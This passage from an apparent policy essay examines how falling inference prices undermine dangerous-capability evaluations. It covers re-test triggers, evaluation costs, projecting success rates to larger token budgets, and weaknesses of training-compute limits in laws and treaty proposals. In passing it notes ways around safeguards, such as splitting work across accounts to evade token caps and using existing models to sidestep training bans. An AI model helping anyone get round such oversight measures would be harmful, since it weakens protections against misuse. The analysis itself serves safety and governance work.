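### What happens between the dates

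The formula assumes that costs fall smoothly, but a listed price usually stays the same for months and then changes in a day. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, effective immediately, three weeks after releasing it (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). The input price fell from $1 to 20 cents per million tokens (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*).

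On AISI's illustrative curve, a fivefold price cut immediately adds 12.5 points. If OpenAI had tested Luna on the day of release and scheduled the next test for six months later, the first result would have been out of date for more than five of those months.

The alternative is a re-test trigger tied to an event. The table compares four possible triggers with a fixed date.

| Event | Example from 2026 | Would a six-monthly test of the same model catch it? |
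|---|---|---|
| Price cut | GPT-5.6 Luna, 80% cheaper | Yes, but up to six months late |
| Higher usage limit | Subscribers' credits go further | Only if testers also price the subscription |
| New agent tool | Software that preserves GPT-6 Astra's reasoning | Yes, if testers use the new tool |
| Cheaper model with the same score | GPT-6 Luna, compared with GPT-5.6 Luna | No |

The second example comes from the same announcement as the first. iClarified's *OpenAI Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna Pricing by 80%, Terra by 20%* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reduced the credits that subscribers to two of its products use, so they could run more for the same monthly fee. Testers who check only the price per token would miss a change like this if it came without a price cut.

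Retesting a model on fixed dates misses the release of a cheaper successor. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. The output price was less than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's at the time. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model also improved on its predecessor's benchmark scores. Retesting GPT-5.6 Luna would not show what GPT-6 Luna can do. Testers could close this gap by scheduling tests for each dangerous skill instead of each model. On each date, they would run the same test on the cheapest recent models, including competitors', and record the lowest cost of passing.

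Triggers can also miss gradual price cuts. A rule that responds only to cuts of 50% or more would ignore four successive cuts of 20%, although together they reduce the price by 59%. The rule should therefore compare today's price with the price at the last test. It is convenient to test again whenever the price has halved, which by definition limits the miss to *s* points, or 5.4 in AISI's illustration.

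For an open-weight model, the rule also has to track the cheapest host's price. *Observations about LLM inference pricing* found that the most expensive host of a given model often charges at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Someone tracking a more expensive host could miss a price difference equivalent to nearly 18 points on the illustrative curve.

A developer can also make a model cheaper to run without cutting its price. 江 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售*, notes that OpenAI had cut its serving costs by 20% with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI passed savings on to customers by cutting the prices of Luna and Terra but left Sol's price unchanged, so a criminal paying for Sol by the token would have seen no difference. The lower serving cost could still matter for a threshold on automated AI research, because a developer that uses its own model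 pays the serving cost.

Fixed dates and triggers work best together because they call for different amounts of work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after a change, testers need to revisit only the parts of an evaluation whose conditions or assumptions it affects. If Heron's testers recorded its whole curve in tokens, then after a price cut they have to redo only the cost calculation, which takes minutes. A new agent tool changes the curve, so they have to run the model again. A developer could recalculate the cost each time the price halves and run full tests only on fixed dates or when major new tools come out.

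Current practice falls short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting tests, asks testers to define in advance what would make them reconsider an evaluation. Its examples are shifts in performance, worn-out or leaked tests, and changes to the model or system. They do not include price. Under one developer's framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the company "may" test more often if progress suggests its safety buffer is too small, which leaves the decision to the company.

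### What testing again costs

Confirming an old result is much cheaper than testing the same model with new tools. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes how a benchmark in which AI agents play games grew from 23 models to 39. Re-checking 15 unchanged models cost $11,700, or $780 each, while adding 16 new models cost $639,100, or about $40,000 each. The testers reran another eight models because they had updated the software that connects models to the games. These needed about 4,300 episodes each, compared with 5,100 for a new model and 140 for an unchanged one.

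The re-checks were small because they only had to confirm rankings. A scheduled safety test meant to catch gains from better tools is more like testing the eight models with updated software, so it will probably cost a developer nearly as much as the first test.

A test must also be large enough to detect the change. If attempts are independent, testers need roughly 200 in each of two tests to clearly distinguish a rise from 30% to 39% from chance. At the $10 average that AISI reported for runs of up to 50 million tokens, 200 attempts cost about $2,000. For Heron, they would cost $20,000 at the affordable budget of $100 per attempt and $2 million at $10,000 per attempt.

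METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models once on nine benchmarks, and that eight runs would cost about $320,000. It also reports that government AI safety institutes and academic groups now run out of money before they reach technical limits.

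Much of this spending goes to running the same tests twice. Hugging Face recommends that testers publish the full record of each run in a shared format. The most useful detail for re-testing would be the number of tokens each successful attempt had used by the time it succeeded, since anyone could then recalculate the result at a new price.

Staff time may be harder to find than money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs that should in theory finish in a day but takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR has published time horizons for 33 models, and testing them all every six months, one at a time, would take 66 to 132 weeks of work each year. METR already skips some new releases for lack of capacity.

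Re-tests would need the same testers as new models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection that limits how much they can run. These limits are partly an argument for a schedule, because testers can buy as much access as they can afford once a model is on sale. In a second test a month after release, they could run the long attempts they didn't have time for in the first.

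AI companies also tend to cut prices around the same time. PYMNTS describes similar cuts by OpenAI and its two biggest rivals over a few weeks in the summer of 2026. If every cut required a full test, evaluators would have to run all of these tests at once, whereas scheduled tests can be spread over the year.

### Tests that wear out

METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, doubling the number that take a person eight hours or more. By the next month, the best models could do nearly all of the tasks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. It predicts that by mid-2027, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities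 in the leading models.

METR has since added much longer tasks. It also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People still have to write the replacements. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

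Tests that have become too easy or whose questions have leaked are less of a problem for re-testing old models than for testing new ones. A model that failed a test at release has plenty of room to improve on it. Its weights are also fixed, so questions that leak after its training can't raise its score unless it can search the internet or someone trains it further. An old test may therefore remain useful for old models after it can no longer distinguish between new ones.

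Replacing the tasks creates a different problem, because the score can change when the model hasn't. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mainly because of changes to the tasks and random noise. *Reliability of AI Agents* similarly found that changes in which people reviewed the agent's work had concealed a real improvement. Testers should therefore keep some of the original tasks in every later test and run them with both the original software and the new. A rise with the original software at a larger budget would reflect the extra tokens, and any further rise with the new software would reflect better tools.

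### Models that nobody sells any more

METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models for that update, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Once a closed model is withdrawn from sale, only its developer can run it, but criminals can't buy access either, so the duty to re-test it for misuse could reasonably end then. The duty should resume if the developer puts the model back on sale, uses it widely inside the company, or learns that someone has stolen the weights.

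Copies of an open-weight model keep working after its developer loses interest or goes out of business. A public body such as AISI seems the best choice for testing these models, because it doesn't need the developer's permission. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies that give them access voluntarily, which isn't necessary for testing downloaded weights. METR says it needs a host that runs an open model correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks, but a public body could avoid relying on a host by renting chips and running the model itself.

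A retesting schedule wouldn't have to cover every old model. Once a newer open-weight model can do the same dangerous tasks for less money, the older one adds little risk, so retesting a list of the cheapest capable models would be enough.

The United States has not settled who should do this work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the government's process is voluntary, and that some officials and executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. That seems unlikely for models still under development because the companies compete so fiercely, but any of them can already download and test a rival's open weights.

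### After a failed re-test

Suppose a later test puts Heron above its threshold. If Heron is a hosted model, which people can use only through its developer or an approved provider, the developer can still filter dangerous requests more strictly, limit long agent runs to verified customers, or withdraw the model. Even an important product can come off the market. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* mentions a period in 2026 when Anthropic rolled back Fable, one of its leading models.

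The developer can also limit the token budget directly. Heron fails every attempt at 10 million tokens, so a cap at that level would block the dangerous tasks without affecting most ordinary use. Users could evade the cap by opening several accounts, or by saving their notes and continuing in a new session, so the developer would have to watch for linked accounts. The cap would also stop legitimate projects as large as the rewrite of Bun, unless their owners went through verification.

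None of this undoes what happened before the test. Users keep the work they have already done with Heron, and a competitor may have trained a smaller model on its answers. Shorter intervals between tests leave less time for this to happen.

If Heron's weights are public, its developer can't recall them. It can ask hosting companies to stop serving Heron, which would stop people who can't run such a large model. Others could still rent chips and run it themselves. A failed test is still useful to defenders. Software companies could look for the flaws that Heron can now find cheaply, and the developer could keep the weights of its next model private.

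Those measures reduce the harm without removing the capability, so a developer of open weights needs to know before release what people will be able to do with the model once it is cheaper to run. Heron's testers already had the relevant result, a 60% success rate at a billion tokens. If the weights were going to be released openly, the $10,000 cost of an attempt at the time would not have justified setting that result aside.

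## Should thresholds be set by projected costs instead?

Retesting a model shows that a skill has become affordable, but possibly months after it did. To account for falling prices in advance, a developer can instead decide before release how long the test result must remain valid, estimate what people will be able to afford by the end of that period, and test the model at that budget now. However, the developer then has to defend a forecast, and the tests can get very expensive.

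### Which budget to test

Let *A* be the affordable budget today and *H* the number of years the verdict must cover. If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, then in *H* years *A* will buy what costs *r*ᴴ times as much today. The budget to test at, in today's prices, is therefore

*B*\* = *A* × *r*ᴴ.

The table works this out for *A* = $1,000, the most that RAND's scale gives an amateur for a whole operation.

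| *r* | *B*\* for one year | *B*\* for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | $1,700 | $2,890 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The budget varies about sixfold over one year and 35-fold over two, depending on the choice of *r*. If users also spend more each year, *r* has to be multiplied by the annual growth factor of their spending.

The right *r* depends on what the developer is deciding. To choose safeguards for Heron, it needs the rate at which Heron itself gets cheaper to use, which might be about 3 for an open-weight model whose users get better chips and faster software. An *r* of 10 is the rate for the cheapest way to get the skill from any model. A test at the budget based on that rate gives an idea of what a cheap successor will do, but stricter safeguards on Heron wouldn't stop anyone from using the successor.

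*H* depends on how the developer releases the model. For a closed model, the verdict only has to last until the next review, because the developer can add safeguards then. With six months between reviews and *r* = 10, *B*\* is just over three times *A*. Nobody can add safeguards to open weights after release, so *H* should run until newer open models do the same work for less.

Heron's affordable budget was $100, and if its curve is straight, it reaches its 50% threshold at about $4,600. If Heron were a closed model reviewed every six months, it would need a test at about $316, where it succeeds in 15% of attempts. If it were an open-weight model, it might cross the threshold in two and a half years at the *r* of 4.6 that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond. That rate includes newer models, so Heron's own cost may fall more slowly. The same measurements could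 therefore justify ordinary safeguards for a hosted Heron but not a release of its weights.

### Brown's proposals and the $10 million attempt

Brown, the OpenAI researcher, argues that a single benchmark score hides trends that matter for safety. In June 2026, Brown proposed that developers report performance against tokens, cost or time, test at several budgets, project the results to higher budgets, and state the uncertainty of those projections. Safety frameworks would then have to account for realistic heavy use.

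Cerruti makes a similar case in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*. A large enough payoff can justify a large bill for an attacker, so a safety claim should come with a label stating the conditions under which it holds, including the budget.

Projecting is necessary because *B*\* quickly exceeds what anyone can spend on testing. For an individual professional with $10,000, at *r* = 10, a verdict that has to last three years requires a test at $10 million per attempt. Two hundred attempts would cost $2 billion. METR sought $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, which would pay for half of one attempt.

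Time would also be a constraint. At Heron's price, $10 million buys a trillion tokens. One copy writing 100 tokens a second would take 317 years to produce them, and a thousand copies working together would still take nearly four months. Axios reports that good tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build even at present budgets.

### Projecting from cheaper runs

Suppose testers need to know how a model performs at $10,000 per attempt, and the threshold is 50%. They make 200 attempts each at $10, $100 and $1,000, and the model succeeds in 8%, 20% and 32% of them. They then fit the line

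success rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(budget).

The best fit has *b* = 12 points per tenfold increase and *a* = −4. At $10,000 the logarithm is 4, so the projected success rate is 44%.

They also need a range for the projection. With 200 attempts at each budget, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 53%. The top of that interval is above the threshold, so they can't rule out that the model crosses it. They can either treat the model as above the threshold or run more attempts to narrow the interval. Nearly 90% of the uncertainty comes from the $1,000 result, so extra attempts there help the most. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that applies the same idea by continuing to run tests where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise enough.

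The 600 attempts cost at most $222,000, compared with $2 million for 200 attempts at $10,000. Testers can save a little more by recording how much each $1,000 run had spent when it succeeded, since a run that succeeded after $80 would also have succeeded with a $100 cap. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* builds its curves this way.

METR warns that the two methods give the same answer only if a model's behavior doesn't depend on the budget it expects. A person with a week plans differently from a person with a day, and a model told its budget may do the same. Testers should therefore also make a few attempts at the full $10,000. Ten attempts would cost $100,000 and would be too few to distinguish a 44% success rate from 32%, but they would probably reveal a true rate of 90%.

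### When the line is wrong

The interval of 35% to 53% accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that the curve stays straight for another factor of ten, but the curve could bend in several ways.

**Success rates may level off as budgets grow.** In a joint testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), success rates rose much more slowly after 150,000 tokens. For one model, a far larger budget added almost nothing on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A line fitted to the runs with the smallest budgets would have predicted steady gains. Testers also can't assume that gains will slow at the same budget on every test, because *When Agents Slow Down* found that this point differed between benchmarks.

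Some plateaus come from the test itself, for example a limit on the number of turns. Testers should check why failed runs ended. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models got no feedback, 92% of runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and only 8% used up their tokens. Raising the token cap would have changed little, but software that pushed the model to try something new might have helped.

A larger budget can make results worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an agent that had to estimate redshift, which astronomers use to work out how far away galaxies are. When the agent had the least information about the task, its average score fell from −0.43 to −0.71 as the budget grew (a perfect score is 1), apparently because it pursued a wrong approach further. When it had more information, extra budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. Testers should therefore give the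 model whatever an informed criminal would give it, or they may underestimate how much its scores improve with budget.

**The success rate may climb again after it seems to level off.** If half the problems in a test had a 20% chance of being solved per attempt and the other half had a 0.1% chance, a model would solve about 10% of the test with one attempt per problem, 45% with ten, 55% with a hundred and 82% with a thousand. Testers who stopped at a hundred would see a curve that had nearly levelled off, and would miss the later gains on the harder problems.

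Jumps can be sharper on long tasks. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a line fitted to complete successes at 1, 5 and 20 million tokens would be flat at zero and would predict zero at larger budgets too. Partial scores give some warning. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, so testers can see a model getting further as the budget grows, even if it never finishes.

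**The test may have too few long tasks.** AISI estimates that ten times as many tokens are enough for tasks that take a person about 10 to 27 times as long. If the low-budget runs mostly solve one-hour tasks, a projection to ten times the tokens covers tasks of about 10 to 27 hours. The longest task in AISI's set of short security exercises takes a person 12 hours. Some recent models completed nearly all of the longest exercises even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and AISI says the tasks aren't long enough to show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones. A projection from such a test levels off near 100% and provides very little evidence about how a model would perform in a month-long operation.

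### How well have such forecasts done?

The closest thing to a direct test comes from *EdgeBench* (2026), in which five models worked on 134 long tasks for 12 hours each, three times per task. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the average scores from the first 6.5 hours:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^*β*).

*S*max is the highest score the model would reach, *t*mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and *β* sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point for every model. That is impressive, but going from 6.5 to 12 hours is less than a doubling, while a one-year projection at *r* = 10 requires extending the curve tenfold.

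The same data show how accurate a straight-line projection would have been over a longer period. The table projects each model's score at 12 hours by extending a line through its average scores at 2 and 4 hours, with time on a logarithmic axis.

| Model | Score at 2 hours | Score at 4 hours | Straight-line forecast for 12 hours | Actual score at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 56.3 | 51.3 |
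| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 33.1 | 31.0 |

The line was right for one model and too high for the other four, by up to five points. For a safety threshold, a forecast that is too high is better than one that is too low, because it leads to safeguards that come too early.

The error probably reverses for skills a model has barely acquired. Suppose a dangerous skill follows the *EdgeBench* curve with budget in place of time, a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint of $10,000 and *β* = 1. The model then succeeds in 0.1% of attempts at $10, 1% at $100 and 9% at $1,000. A straight line through those results predicts about 12% at $10,000, but the actual rate is 50%. Testers who see a low but accelerating success rate should therefore also fit an S-shaped curve and report the higher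 projection.

Averages are also easier to predict than single tasks, where *EdgeBench* found long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used scores at 2 and 4 hours to predict later scores for 252 task-model pairs. The median error was about 4% of the actual score at 6 hours and 11% at 12 hours. Going from 4 to 12 hours triples the time, which is about as far as a one-year projection at *r* = 3 has to reach. Thresholds often depend on a few particular tasks, so these single-task errors are more relevant to them than errors in averages.

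The best evidence on predicting the results of many separate attempts comes from Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They predicted the results of up to a thousand attempts per problem from a hundred or fewer, and checked the predictions against 10,000 real attempts. The usual method, fitting a line to the logarithms of success rate and attempts, did badly. They did better by estimating how difficulty varies across the problems and by spending more attempts on the hardest ones, which determine the results at large budgets. Their method assumes that every attempt starts from scratch, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its mistakes.

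Testers also need several runs of each task. If a model solves half of 100 tasks on one try each, it might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always solve 50 of them and never solve the others. Retrying would help a great deal in the first case but not in the second. Running each task a second time would distinguish the two cases, because the model would succeed twice on about 25 tasks in the first and on 50 in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about time horizons. The same horizon curve can fit models whose risk of failing from one minute to the next rises, falls or stays level as they get further into a task, and repeated runs of the same task can show which.

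Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could complete, and concluded that evaluators will still have to run larger tests.

AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, though it still lists whether this is possible as an open question. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the amounts testers must spend before a low score is informative about the model. To do this, it checks whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as its budget grows. Until those methods exist, projecting to ten times the budget of the most expensive runs seems defensible if testers check the projection with a few runs at that budget, but projecting to a thousand times would be mostly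 guesswork.

### Objections to projecting

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows *r*. In the worked example, with *A* = $1,000 and two years to cover, *r* = 1.7 gives a budget of $2,890 and a projected success rate of 38%, which is below the threshold. If *r* = 10, the budget is $100,000 and the projected success rate is 56%, which is above it.

Shortening the period to one year helps. The projections are then 35% and 44%, so the central estimate is below 50% despite the disagreement about *r*. The developer could promise a verdict for one year and then make a new one.

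It can also add a safety margin by multiplying *B*\* by a factor such as three. At *r* = 10, this covers nearly six extra months of falling prices. In the one-year example, it raises the projected success rate from 44% to just under 50%. The size of the margin is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic dropped a similar buffer in 2024 partly because nobody could say how large it should be. Past forecasting errors are one guide to the size. A forecast for GPQA Diamond made in January 2025 with *r* = 13 would have been wrong by a factor of nearly twenty within 18 months, although Roodman and Bye chose that case because it was extreme.

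The next objection is that setting thresholds by projected costs imposes safeguards for abilities that hardly anyone can afford to use. Filters and identity checks also hinder honest users, including security staff looking for flaws in their own software. If *r* turns out to be low, those users will have put up with these safeguards for years for little benefit.

For a closed model, the developer can avoid most of this by preparing the safeguards before release and switching them on as the price approaches *A*. It could apply them to the heaviest users first, since the projected risk comes from attempts that use a great many tokens. An open-weight developer can't do this, and may have to hold back a model that would have been harmless for two years. It could offer the model as a hosted service in the meantime and release the weights later, once defenders have had time to use it. Delaying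 the weights is a real drawback, and whether it is justified depends on how bad the misuse would be.

I find the last objection the most worrying. A developer that wants to release a model can choose an *r* low enough to keep it under the threshold. In the two-year example, any *r* below 5.6 does this. The MIT range is 5 to 10, so the developer could cite a respectable study to justify using 5.

An outside body could set the rate instead and publish it before developers run their tests. Developers could assume a faster fall but not a slower one. The same body should also set *A*, because assuming poorer criminals would have the same effect as assuming a slower fall. A public institute such as AISI would be a reasonable choice, particularly if it measured *r* on its own private tests of dangerous skills, since published rates come mostly from mathematics and science exams.

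### Dollars, tokens or computation

A threshold also needs a unit. The table describes one successful attempt in three units for each of three cases: Heron at release, Heron after a tenfold price cut, and the earlier example of a successor that uses half the tokens and a third of the computation per token.

| | Heron at release | Heron after the price cut | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $10,000 | $1,000 | $830 |
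| Tokens | 1 billion | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Arithmetic operations | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁹ |

Only the dollar figure reflects the price cut, and only it can be compared with a criminal's budget. But a dollar limit covers more computation as prices fall, so it specifies a fixed amount of testing only if it includes a date, as in "$10,000 at December 2026 prices."

Tokens are easy to count, and anyone can repeat a test that has a token limit, but models differ in how much they accomplish per token. In *OpenRUA*, Claude Sonnet 5 took a median of 301 turns per attempt, compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5.1, and succeeded about a third as often. A shared token limit would have treated the two models' tokens as equivalent.

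Computation is a fairer basis than price for comparing models, and a company can't change it by selling below cost. For an open-weight model, anyone can estimate it from the number of active parameters. Developers of closed models rarely publish that number, so outsiders couldn't check how much computation those models use. The price of an operation also changes, so a limit set in computation has to be converted into money to determine who can afford an attempt.

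The best arrangement is probably to set *A* in dollars, cap the test in tokens, and publish the prices used to convert between the two. METR adds that the budget should ideally include every cost of an attempt, such as running experiments. For a biological weapon, laboratory work could easily cost more than the tokens.

One dollar figure won't suit every task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending on AI has grown partly because models now do larger tasks. A $1,000 budget is generous for a task that would take a person an hour, but tight for one that would take a month. Testers could set *A* as a share of what people would charge for the same task. Current tests often allow far less than people would charge. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr notes that agents spend at most a few dollars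 on WeirdML tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labor. At *r* = 10, this roughly hundredfold gap would close in two years.

### Project before release, then watch the price

Projection and re-testing make up for each other's weaknesses. A projection covers the months between release and the first scheduled re-test, and the re-test corrects the projection if prices or tools change faster than expected.

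Under a combined rule, the developer would publish *A*, *H* and a range for *r* before release, and test or project up to *B*\*. Suppose it uses *A* = $1,000, *H* = one year and an *r* between 3 and 10, so its verdict covers attempts costing up to $10,000 today. After six months, a $10,000 attempt should cost between about $3,200 and $5,800. If the cost is below that range, the developer recalculates when the verdict will expire and tests again before then. If it is above the range, the verdict can last longer and the developer might relax some safeguards.

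For example, the price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell 80% three weeks after its release, so $1,000 bought what $5,000 had bought before. A developer that had tested up to $10,000 would still be covered, but its margin would shrink from a factor of ten to a factor of two. At *r* = 10, that margin would last less than four months, so the developer would have to test again within that time instead of after a year.

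If the same developer had assumed *r* = 1.7, it would have tested only up to $1,700, and the verdict would have expired on the day of the price cut. Assuming a conveniently low *r* therefore benefits a developer less under the combined rule, because the developer has to test again sooner.

The developer should still re-test after any major new agent tool, because the price range doesn't account for such tools. Developers of open-weight models should use a long *H*, the fastest *r* the evidence reasonably supports, and the top of the projected range, because only the projection can prevent harm in their case.

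## What do falling costs mean for agreements that limit only training?

Re-tests and cost projections both measure what a model can do for a given sum of money. Most laws and treaty proposals on advanced AI use a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train the model, and set no limit on the computation spent running it. If a smaller model can match a larger one by using more tokens, a limit on training computation weakens as inference gets cheaper. One recent estimate is that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference to perform as well. How soon people can afford that depends on which price declines would continue under such an agreement.

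### Why rules count training computation

A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will take before starting it, but can't reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore use computation as a proxy for capabilities, which they would prefer to limit directly. Training a leading model also takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which are hard to hide from inspectors.

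| Rule | Operations used in training | What applies above that amount |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, which also depend on the developer's revenue |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
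| Same treaty, further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Ban |
| Same treaty, any training run | 10²⁴ | Ban |

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one imposes any duty tied to inference. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are supposed to consider inference when they assess a model, but the code applies only to models already classed as posing a systemic risk.

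The EU threshold dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it would exempt more models at a time when larger inference budgets are making small models more capable.

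The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the treaty to stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. People could keep using existing AI services on monitored chips, and anyone could own up to 16 NVIDIA H100s, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, which makes a banned training run impractical.

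Inference needs far less computation than training. Heron's billion-token attempt takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so those 16 chips could finish it in about three and a half hours at the same speed if many copies of the model could share the work. At a tenth of that speed, they would take about a day and a half.

Scher and colleagues leave inference unrestricted partly because checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much to speed up work on creating superintelligence. That judgment looks weaker now that METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

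### Ord's argument and the case for keeping the limits

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. This fits an older estimate that ten times as much inference helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. By that estimate, 10,000 times as much inference would help about as much as 81 to 10,000 times as much training, a range that includes the thousandfold difference in Ord's example.

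Ord expects the problem to appear first on a small number of important tasks, where someone might use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference. Nobody could afford that for every question a chatbot answers, but a person who wants one dangerous result would only have to pay for the inference needed to get it.

Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon training limits. Performance often levels off as a model uses more inference, and models trained with more computation also benefit from extra inference. The most capable systems will therefore probably still need large training runs.

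Growth in frontier training strengthens this counterargument. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 125-fold in three years. At a rate of 25 times as much inference for each tenfold increase in training, a model held to a fixed training limit would need about 860 times as much inference to make up for three years of that growth. Its capability would probably level off before inference reached that amount.

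This reasoning applies to laws like the EU's, which allow larger training runs. A treaty that banned them everywhere would stop the frontier from advancing, but the best existing models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of these will have open weights. Anyone trying to get around the treaty with inference would start from one of these existing models instead of training a new one below the limit. The treaty's success would therefore depend heavily on how much more people can get out of the models that exist when it takes effect.

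### How much inference replaces a factor of ten in training?

The factor of 25 comes from an August 2026 analysis by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a MIRI fellow whose conclusions are not necessarily the institute's. Ruiloba Portilla combined benchmark results and token counts from Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's figures for training computation, many of which are estimates. Ruiloba Portilla then grouped the models by training computation and found how many tokens the best-scoring models in each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. The estimated difference in tokens between models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations was 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 25.

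The published token counts don't quite support this: 1.6 million for the smaller training run and 111,300 for the larger, a factor of about 14. Both counts also depend on a single score on one science exam. On a test of reasoning over long documents, a tenfold difference in training corresponded to roughly a tenfold difference in tokens.

Counting tokens also overstates the extra computation, because models trained with less computation are usually smaller and do less arithmetic per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training computation as gpt-oss-20b but uses only about 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. With a similar difference in parameters used per token, a smaller model that processes 25 times as many tokens would use about 18 times as much computation.

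The result agrees with earlier work. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates and their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce one by about a factor of ten in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

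Their estimates vary a lot with how easily someone can check an answer. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts can replace at most a factor of 10 in training, and this takes 28 times as much inference. When answers are easy to check, as they may be in hacking, repeated attempts can replace a factor of 1,000, but this takes a million times as much inference. That would be enough for the jump in Ord's example, though with a hundred times the inference Ord assumed.

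Ruiloba Portilla's rate fits Ord's example better. If 25 times as much inference replaces a tenfold increase in training, 10,000 times as much replaces about a 720-fold increase, which would take a 10²⁴ model most of the way to 10²⁷. The disagreement is about whether a model can keep improving over such a large increase in inference. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off for models from every release period, and models trained with more computation scored higher at any given token budget.

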